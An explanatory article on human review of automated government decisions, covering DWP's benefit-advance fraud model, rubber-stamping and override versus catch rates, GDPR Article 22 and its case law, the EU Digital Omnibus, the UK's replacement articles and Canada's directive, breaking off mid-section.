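# Human review of automated government decisions: what the law requires and whether reviewers rubber-stamp

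## What it means for a human to review an automated decision

Governments use software when they decide who receives a benefit, who gets a visa, how much tax a person owes and sometimes who stays in custody. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or that an official makes based on software's output. In human review, an official who can change the outcome examines that output, either before the decision takes effect or on appeal. European data protection law, a Canadian directive and US federal memoranda all call for human review in some form. Researchers disagree about how much it achieves.

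The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, has employees review requests for benefit advances that software flags as possible fraud. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. DWP made 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the software, describes a classifier that estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent. A DWP employee looks at the available information on each high-risk request and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score and does not know that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in control cases, including some that the model rated as low risk, so a referral is weaker evidence of fraud than it would otherwise be. A claimant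 who is refused can ask again or appeal. Requests that aren't picked out by any fraud control go through automatically, usually on the same day. Claimants who are flagged and then cleared by an employee wait a median of one day.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same software, gives some idea of how the employees handle the flags. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, but employees refused payment to flagged people in the older group only 0.58 times as often. The model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, and employees refused flagged people in both groups at about the same rate. If employees had refused every flagged person, refusal rates would not have differed by age, so they evidently cleared some of the people the model flagged.

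Clearing them did not remove the whole burden. The National Audit Office (NAO) reports in NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the over-referred groups, older claimants and non-UK nationals, were also more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims. A watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), looked into the nationality question and closed its inquiry in August 2026. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had satisfied it, partly with classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. (A model can still flag non-nationals more often without using nationality, through other features of their claims.)

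### Advice, approval and appeal

DWP calls its employee's decision the "ultimate safeguard". An official can be involved at any of three points in the process, and how effective this kind of safeguard can be depends partly on which one.

In one arrangement, a person makes the decision with advice from an automated system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines child-welfare call workers who see a risk score when deciding whether to screen in a case. The score is one of several pieces of information, and workers can also use whatever else they know. For some cases, though, the screen shows a "mandatory" screen-in, which workers can still override. The advice then starts to resemble a proposed decision that the worker approves or rejects.

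Approving a decision before it takes effect is a different job. The software has already produced an outcome, or most of one, and the official lets it through or stops it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies the official's role by what would happen if the official did nothing. The official is a "gate" if the output cannot take effect without a sign-off, and a "switch" if the software acts by default and the official merely has a chance to veto it. When officials have too much work, a gate produces a visible queue unless they start clicking through it, but a switch produces no sign of the overload because unreviewed decisions take effect anyway. The DWP employee is a gate for flagged requests and has no role in most of the others.

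On appeal, an official reviews the decision only after it has taken effect, and usually only because someone has complained. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that European data protection law gives people rights over solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no human takes a meaningful part. They can obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome. An appeal can give one case a thorough second look, but it does nothing for people who never file. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them.

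Real systems mix these positions. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) distinguishes six ways for software and people to share a decision, from software that lays out options for an official to software that does everything itself. One of the six reverses the usual roles in review, with the human deciding and the software replacing that decision with a different one.

Whether a decision counts as solely automated depends partly on when a human reviews it. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO, the UK regulator, says this involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and in every case. Spot checks do not qualify, because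 they leave some people's decisions unreviewed. Review that happens only when a customer challenges the result does not qualify either. An appeal is therefore a remedy for a solely automated decision, and the decision still counts as solely automated.

Two officials in the same position can also reach their judgements in different ways. Baum and Laux distinguish judgement formed independently of the system from judgement formed through it. An official who reads the file and forms a view before comparing it with the software's output is an independent check, whereas one who already knows the output may see mainly the facts that fit it. That is a reason for DWP to hide its risk score from the employee, although doing so cannot make the employee fully independent, because the software still strongly influences which requests the employee sees.

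### What lawmakers want from it

Most obviously, lawmakers want reviewers to catch errors before they hurt anyone. This matters more with software than with a single careless clerk because, as ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) notes, a fault such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people. Lawmakers also want someone to treat the claimant as an individual, since a pattern that holds for most people like her may not hold for her. They want an identifiable official to answer for the decision, so that nobody can blame the computer. And they want officials who can say no, as a restraint on the government's power over the people it governs.

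A review can meet some of these aims without meeting others. An official who reads every file with care and finds nothing to change has corrected no errors, but the claimant has still had a hearing from a person who can be held to account. A clerk who signs a thousand refusals a day can be blamed for them, but does very little to correct errors or give claimants a hearing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, cautions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

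### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without an examination that could have led to a different result. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* illustrates it with an example from private recruitment, where the same legal test applies. A manager can see each candidate's answers and score (red, amber or green) and has been trained to review everyone. In practice, the manager gives the green candidates a real review but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button each time.

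Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to software in US public benefits, lists it among the habits that reviewers need continuing support and training to resist. It differs from rubber-stamping, which is a way of handling a case rather than a tendency of mind. An official can study a file for an hour and still give the machine's answer too much weight. Another can distrust the machine and approve its outputs anyway, because there are 200 more in the queue or because, as the EDPS observes, overriding a recommendation that later proves right may bring trouble. Training people to be sceptical might help the first official but would do little for the second.

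The legal standard for real rather than token review is meaningful human involvement, which requires the reviewer to have the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticised policies for condemning rubber-stamping without giving a standard for recognising meaningful oversight. The ICO's draft guidance partly provides one by asking for discretion to alter the decision, training in the system's limits and attention to the data behind it. Most of these requirements concern what the reviewer is able to do. It is harder to see from outside whether the reviewer does it, so numerical evidence is useful.

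### Two rates

The override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure for an office to produce. A low rate can be a sign that reviewers are applying a system's recommendations "routinely", which regulators have long told them not to do (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). It does not prove this, because reviewers also agree with a system when it is right. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes persistent agreement with a model, even on cases that the system has marked as uncertain, only as "consistent with rubber-stamping".

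The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, is more informative than the override rate, the share of all outputs they change. Suppose that software decides 10,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and gets 1,000 wrong. Reviewers change 100 outputs, correcting 60 errors and introducing 40 new ones. The override rate is 1% (100 of 10,000), and the catch rate is 6% (60 of 1,000). After review, 980 people have a wrong decision instead of 1,000.

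Those reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones fairly well, but they hardly ever act on that judgment. Of the hundred outputs they picked, 60 were wrong, compared with about 10 in a hundred picked at random.

Now suppose the software is wrong in only 100 cases and reviewers again change 100 outputs. The override rate is still 1%, whether the reviewers corrected all 100 errors or missed them all and changed 100 correct outputs instead.

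| Invented case (10,000 outputs) | Wrong before review | Outputs changed | Override rate | Catch rate | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone software, few overrides | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 6% | 40 | 980 |
| Accurate software, perfect overrides | 100 | 100 | 1% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate software, misplaced overrides | 100 | 100 | 1% | 0% | 100 | 200 |
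| Error-prone software, everything overridden | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 9,000 | 9,000 |

A low override rate does not show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping unless we also know how often the software errs. Reviewers cannot correct more outputs than they change, so the share of errors they catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If the software errs in 10% of cases and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most 10% of the errors. If it errs in only 1% of cases, the same override rate could mean they catch every error.

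The last row of the table guards against the opposite mistake. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses a mathematical model of error checking to show that, if false alarms were not limited or penalized, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. A catch rate should therefore be reported with the number of correct outputs spoiled. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. In these terms, a reviewer who becomes readier to intervene will usually catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs, without getting any better at telling them apart. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes some people who miss erroneous outputs because they rely too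 much on the system, and others who override accurate ones because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In its fairness assessment, DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses payment. By that definition, every flag would count as correct if staff refused all flagged requests without reading them. Such errors could also persist, because the model learns from the outcomes of past requests. A diagram of the process in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the result of each human review going back into the algorithm. The control cases help somewhat. DWP found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as its random sample, but staff judged the cases in both groups.

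Outsiders also cannot work out the simpler figure, the share of high-risk requests that staff rejected. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, reports that staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had rated as high risk over three years. The department withholds the scale of the model's use from its public record, so there is no total to compare the 7,000 with. Schofield also concedes that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent.

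One way around the problem is to check the reviewers' agreements as well as their overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists auditing a sample of agreements among the known remedies for rubber-stamping. In the first invented case, reviewers approved 9,900 outputs, of which 940 were wrong, so auditors who independently rechecked 500 of them should find about 47 errors. Where review was perfect, they should find none. This works only if the auditors judge better than the reviewers did, or at least don't tend to miss the same errors. Discretionary decisions may also have no agreed right answer to audit against.

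### Where opinion divides

Several disputes about human review are factual. One is whether officials defer to software, and if so, whether they do it generally or mainly when its output suits what they already believe. Another is whether officials' changes tend to correct errors and so improve decisions. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which covers policing and general-purpose AI, argues that real oversight demands the same time, attention and expertise that the software was supposed to free up. If that also holds for benefits and visas, an office may have to choose between reviewing properly and saving money. The last question is whether a government that still needs many officials to approve its decisions is any harder to misuse than one that needs only the software, when most of those officials approve nearly all of them.

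## GDPR Article 22 and the limit on decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is the best-known legal limit on automated decisions. Since May 2018, it has given people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them, whether made by governments or companies, except in three situations. Governments mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by statute, which is the only one where the text does not guarantee human review. An agency can also stay outside the article by having a human take part in each decision, so much of the case law is about how much that human has to do.

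### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule began in France. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported on a government plan, SAFARI, to link the state's files on its citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978, whose second article covered decisions that assess a person's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrators and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for the decision. Another article gave people the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

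French judges could not use these profiles at all, while a clerk could use one if the decision also rested on something else. The EU adopted the weaker rule for everyone. Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects if it rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate something about them, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. States could make exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised, as long as the person's legitimate interests were protected.

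In a 1992 memorandum on an earlier draft, the European Commission had warned that a machine's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. This is a fair description of automation bias, which arises when a human takes part in the decision. But the article that came out of the draft applied only to decisions made with no human involvement, so it did not address this danger.

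Few people used Article 15 in court, and organisations could easily escape it. In a 2014 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency, the country's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score was not an automated decision if it only gave a person a basis for the final decision.

### Article 22 clause by clause

Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it produces legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate a person or predict what they will do. Government decisions often meet the last condition. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's national data protection regulators gave refusal of child or housing benefit, refusal of entry to a country and denial of citizenship as examples of legal effects.

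Article 22 is worded as a right, but regulators read it as a prohibition, which an organisation must obey whether or not anyone complains. The Court of Justice of the EU adopted the same reading in 2023. This matters for people who claim benefits or apply for visas, because many of them would not know they had anything to object to.

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three situations:

- (a) the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person;
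- (b) EU or national law authorises the decision and also lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- (c) the person has given explicit consent.

A government can seldom use the contract exception, because someone who claims a disability benefit or owes tax has no contract with the state. Consent is rarely available either. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, caution against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, and name public authorities as an example. Governments therefore usually have to rely on the remaining exception, authorisation by law.

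Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but only when the decision is based on contract or consent (points (a) and (c) of Article 22(2)). Summaries of the GDPR often present these rights as applying to every automated decision. When a statute authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the suitable measures, and the text of Article 22 does not require human intervention to be one of them. A bank's customer therefore has a stronger textual claim to human intervention than a person whose benefit a ministry has stopped.

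There are two reasons not to overstate the gap. Recital 71 says that such decisions should "in any case" come with safeguards that include human intervention, although a recital guides interpretation and does not bind by itself. The Court of Justice relied on that recital in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, where its guidance to the referring German court listed human intervention and the chance to contest the decision among the minimum safeguards for decisions authorised by statute. If courts hold legislatures to that passage, people will have much the same protection against the state as against a bank, but a legislature that drafts from the article alone could still overlook these safeguards.

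Article 22(4) allows a solely automated decision to use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases there must again be suitable safeguards. This restriction matters to governments because many benefit decisions depend on health. Article 23 lets governments restrict the rights in Article 22 by legislation for important public objectives, including taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

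### How states authorise automated decisions

Germany limits which decisions an authority may automate. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor any margin of judgement in the matter. A ministry that wants to automate a type of decision therefore has to find or obtain a specific provision that permits it.

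Under the German tax code, tax offices can assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing an explanation in a free-text field on the return. Those who know this can get a human to handle their return before the decision takes effect, whereas the right in Article 22(3) usually helps people afterwards.

The German rule keeps software away from the decisions in which an official's judgement matters most. It does less to prevent factual mistakes. Deciding whether someone's income exceeds a threshold involves no discretion, but the software will still get it wrong if the income record is wrong.

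France changed its 1978 law in 2018 to let administrators make individual decisions on the basis of an algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which checks French legislation against the constitution, upheld the change on 12 June 2018 because of the conditions that came with it. The authority must state on the decision that it used an algorithm, and explain the main features of how it works to anyone who asks. The authority may not use sensitive data. If the person appeals to the authority, it cannot rely on the algorithm alone to decide again.

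The Council also barred authorities from basing a decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It reasoned that the authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to them. Read literally, the ban does not exclude machine learning, because an agency could train a model, freeze it, test it and approve it before use. But the agency might still be unable to explain one of the model's decisions in detail, so for some kinds of model the duty to explain may exclude more than the ban on self-revision does.

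The UK used the same exception until 2026. Section 14 of its Data Protection Act 2018 required an authority that made a solely automated decision under statutory powers to notify the person in writing. The person then had a month to ask the authority to reconsider the decision or make a new one that was not solely automated. As with the French appeal, only people who asked for a human decision got one.

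A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and prosecutors when they use personal data to prevent, investigate or punish crime. The EU passed it together with the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision with appropriate safeguards. Those safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention. A suspect therefore has a guarantee that Article 22 leaves out for a benefit claimant. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

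In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice dealt with a related system, in which police units compare airline passengers' records with databases and with risk criteria that officials set in advance. An official must examine each match individually before the authorities act on it. According to figures the Court cited for 2018 and 2019, this examination cleared at least five out of every six people flagged by the automated comparison. The figures don't show how many of the remaining matches were also wrong. Like the French Constitutional Council, the Court ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment without human control.

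### How much a human must do

All these safeguards apply only if the decision is solely automated. The obvious way to avoid them is to have somebody approve the software's output, so the regulators wrote in their 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also advised organisations to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, as part of the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data.

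The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to Uber on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that employees in a specialist risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had or how they had influenced the outcome, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before their accounts were deactivated. The judges found the human involvement little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Uber is a private company, but the same wording applies to a ministry.

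The Court of Justice took a different approach on 7 December 2023, in another case about SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA gave her only a general description because it regarded the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

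The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the person could ask the lender to explain the logic behind it, but only the agency would know, and it would have no duty to tell her. The judgment largely reverses the position Germany's Federal Court of Justice took nine years earlier.

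The Uber ruling and the SCHUFA judgment can lead to different results for the same office. The Amsterdam court looked at what the employees did, while the Court of Justice looked at how much the outcome depended on the score. An experienced official might read every file, have full authority to depart from the score, and agree with it 98% of the time because it is usually right. Her work would probably satisfy the Amsterdam court, but under SCHUFA a claimant could argue that the score effectively determines the outcome.

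The SCHUFA test depends on something close to the override rate, so it can cover an accurate system with careful reviewers as well as an inaccurate one with careless reviewers. But a court can apply it using figures the organisation already holds, without judging how much thought employees give to each decision.

### The Austrian job-seeker case

The fullest test of these ideas on a public authority comes from Austria. In 2016, the country's Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing AMAS, a system that estimates how likely a job seeker is to find work. It started a pilot at the end of 2018. According to an account of the court documents by PPC Land, a trade news site, AMAS uses nine categories of data, including age group, gender, country group, education, health impairment, care responsibilities and the state of the regional labour market. From these it calculates a value that puts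 each person in a group with high, medium or low opportunities.

A job seeker's group affects the help they get. AMS concentrated on placing the high group in jobs quickly and offered the medium group intensive support from its full range of services. People in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not the expensive specialised training. A wrongly classified job seeker could therefore miss a course that might have led to work.

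Austria's data protection authority opened an inquiry in March 2020. In August it banned the system with effect from 1 January 2021, the day AMS had planned to make its use mandatory. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, attributes the ban to insufficient legal grounds for the data processing. The authority argued that the calculation created new information about people and so needed explicit authorisation in law. It also argued that the system could influence advisers without their noticing, and it cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without exercising discretion. AMS answered that its advisers made the decisions.

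The Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS in December 2020. The data protection authority then took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, which overturned the decision on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, and ordered a new assessment. Because it was no longer enough after SCHUFA that an adviser formally had the last word, the lower court had to consider how far the calculated value determined the adviser's decision. The mandatory rollout did not take place in the meantime.

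On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again. It found that the advisers' part in the process was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", and distinguished the case from SCHUFA on that ground. Most of the supporting evidence that PPC Land reports is about how AMS had organised the advisers' work:

- Advisers always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their chances.
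- AMS trained them to look for things that the model left out, such as motivation, debt, housing problems and qualifications beyond a three-point education scale.
- They were allowed, and sometimes obliged, to depart from the calculated value, and the software could not overwrite their correction afterwards.
- They could see an explanation of each classification. If they doubted it, they could ask a designated colleague in the regional office for a plausibility check.
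- They had to discuss the assessment with the job seeker and document any disagreement. Each office also had an ombudsman for complaints.
- Offices tracked advisers' changes, so that managers could step in if someone routinely accepted the system's values.

AMS has a much stronger case than Uber did. Its advisers met the people concerned, which the Uber employees had not done, and they had information that the software lacked, which gives a reviewer a real chance of noticing when the software is wrong. If AMS ran its offices as the court described, it is hard to call the advisers' role symbolic.

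The evidence is weaker on what the advisers did with these powers. The data protection authority argued that people tend to follow algorithms. The court replied that AMS had taken adequate precautions and that there were no indications that advisers treated the value as decisive despite their instructions. But the offices' monitoring should have shown how often advisers changed a classification, and PPC Land reports no such figure from the ruling. In SCHUFA, the finding that lenders followed a low score almost every time was central to the result. The Austrian court's description of the system would fit an adviser who had the training and the interview but changed the value in only 1 case out of 100 just as well as one who changed it in 20.

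An override rate would have given the court evidence beyond the authority's own rules, though it would not have settled the question. In practice, the ruling seems to let an authority establish meaningful human involvement largely through its design of the process, unless someone produces evidence that employees don't follow that design. Job seekers and regulators will struggle to get this evidence because the authority holds the records.

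The court did not allow an ordinary appeal. Eurofound reports no extraordinary appeal, though it notes that the data protection authority could still bring one. For now, the ruling supports AMS's use of the system as long as advisers keep their role.

### The EU's unfinished rewording

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" one of the three existing grounds applied. In their 2018 guidelines, regulators had interpreted "necessary" narrowly, so that a company could not rely on the contract exception if it had a less intrusive way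 to reach the same goal. The Commission's wording would have made clear that a company could automate a decision for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The proposal would have changed less for governments than for companies. A benefits office would still have needed a law that authorised the decision and laid down suitable measures, and the wording of that requirement would not have changed. Article 22(3) would still have guaranteed the right to human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent. The opening of Article 22 would also have remained a restriction, because a decision outside the three grounds would still have been unlawful. But the article would no longer have begun with people's right, which may matter when a court has to interpret a doubtful case.

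The change met resistance in the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate their common position. The first compromise text was the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. It appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed the removal of what it regarded as an attempt to weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards.

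By May the article was back in the negotiations in a different form. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, restores the "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision and merges the three exceptions into the same paragraph. The right to human intervention moves up to paragraph 2 but still covers only decisions based on contract or consent. The drafters rewrote the whole article but did not extend this right to decisions authorised by statute, although the Court of Justice had suggested doing so in SCHUFA. A recital also keeps the Commission's point that a company may leave a decision about a contract to software even if a human could make it.

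The Council then took longer than planned to agree. In June its presidency asked the member states' ambassadors to approve a negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT, the Council took the item off its agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, the use of sensitive data and the training of AI. It mentions no change to Article 22, so it is unclear whether the May wording survived.

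The European Parliament has not settled its position, and talks between the institutions cannot start until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the package on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb. In December 2026 the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because the European People's Party, its largest group, was split. National leaders had asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of the year. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the original Article 22 remains the law in the EU.

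### The UK's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply to decisions made before that date. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The data protection regulator consulted until 29 May 2026 on new guidance, including its criteria for meaningful human involvement.

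Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement into UK legislation, while EU law still relies on guidelines and judgments. Anyone applying the UK test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision, which is close to the question in SCHUFA about how strongly a lender draws on a score. Article 22B keeps a prohibition for decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions for explicit consent and, under further conditions, for contracts and legal authorisation. Other significant decisions are no longer limited to a list of permitted grounds. An authority still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but it doesn't need a statute that specifically authorises automating the decision.

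In return, Article 22C requires the same safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This duty applies whether the decision rests on a contract, consent or a statute, which closes the gap in the EU text. UK claimants therefore have a clearer right to human intervention after the government automates a decision, although they have less protection against it doing so.

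| Text | Starting point | Human intervention when a statute authorises the decision | Contract decisions that a human could also make |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in force in the EU | Right not to be subject, which the Court of Justice treats as a prohibition | Not in the article; the Court of Justice reads it in | Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permitted only on three grounds | Not in the article | Software may decide |
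| Council draft, May 2026 | Right not to be subject | Not in the article | Software may decide, according to a recital |
| UK Articles 22A–22D, in force since February 2026 | Permitted with safeguards, except for sensitive data | Required | Software may decide |

UK police and prosecutors have parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, fully in force since the same day. These rules apply to decisions with an adverse effect, and they contain an exception that Article 22 does not. An authority may leave out the safeguards where necessary, for example, to protect national security or to avoid prejudicing a criminal investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review happens without a request, because the person may not know there is anything to contest. That is a better design for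 people who would never appeal, but nobody outside the authority can see how thorough the review was.

Under section 50D and Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could declare that a quick confirmation by an employee never counts. They could also declare that a weak form of review does count, which would take those decisions outside the safeguards however little the reviewer contributed.

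### The incentive to add a nominal human

Both the EU and the UK rules treat a decision as either solely automated or not. An EU benefit office that lets software refuse claims by itself needs a law that authorises this and protects claimants. It can use health data only under strict conditions, and it must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic. If another office uses the same software but has a clerk confirm each refusal, and the clerk's involvement counts as meaningful, none of the duties specific to Article 22 apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. An office may therefore find it easier to hire a few clerks than to get a law passed that authorises full automation.

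This is fine if the clerk really examines the claims, since everyone then gets a human decision without having to ask. But the office is the first to judge whether its clerk does enough, and a claimant has little chance of checking. The GDPR's firm duty to disclose automated decision-making and explain its logic covers decisions that fall under Article 22. An office that believes, or finds it convenient to believe, that its decisions fall outside the article may therefore never give claimants the information they need to challenge that belief. The Uber drivers had to go to court to find out what the company's employees had done.

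A public authority that breaches Article 22 may also face little penalty. The GDPR sets high maximum fines for such breaches but lets each member state decide whether regulators can fine public bodies, and Austria does not allow it. Austria's employment service did risk losing the use of its system, which is a serious consequence, but only after a regulator had investigated, and the matter was then in dispute for five years.

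The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person formally make the decision, because the score itself can count as the decision. Its effect on governments depends on how courts establish that an official draws strongly on a score, and the Austrian court accepted good procedures and a lack of evidence that officials deferred to the score as enough. Some other rules don't depend on the word "solely". Canada's directive also covers software that only assists an official, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Under Article 22, once reviewers do just enough for their involvement to count as meaningful, an office gains no further legal advantage from giving them more time.

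## Canada's directive and its four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for federal departments that use software to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. The directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 stops applying once a human takes a meaningful part. The department fills in a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines how strict the requirements are. Software may decide by itself at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

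The directive is a policy of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for the federal government. It isn't a statute, so the government can change it without asking Parliament. The minister in charge launched it on 4 March 2019 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians*, 2019). The Secretariat, the civil service department that supports the committee, reviews the directive every two years, and the fourth review ran from 2024 to 2025.

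### Which systems it covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, applies the directive to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process. An administrative decision is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a benefit or on entry to Canada. Software that only shows the officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the file is covered. The UK's fraud model for benefit advances, which only flags requests for an employee to examine, would almost certainly be covered if a Canadian department ran it.

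The directive covers systems that replace or assist human judgement, whether they use machine learning or rules that staff wrote by hand. It does not cover software that only does calculations or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Like Germany's rule on full automation, this exclusion leaves a gap when such software works from wrong facts.

About 97 federal institutions must comply with the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding statute, which is a large gap because tax administration relies heavily on software. The directive also excludes the armed forces and national security systems, although the guide says that departments using security systems for administrative decisions should follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Provinces, which run social assistance, have their own rules. Systems that a department developed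 or bought before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask an internal government board for an exception.

### How a department calculates the level

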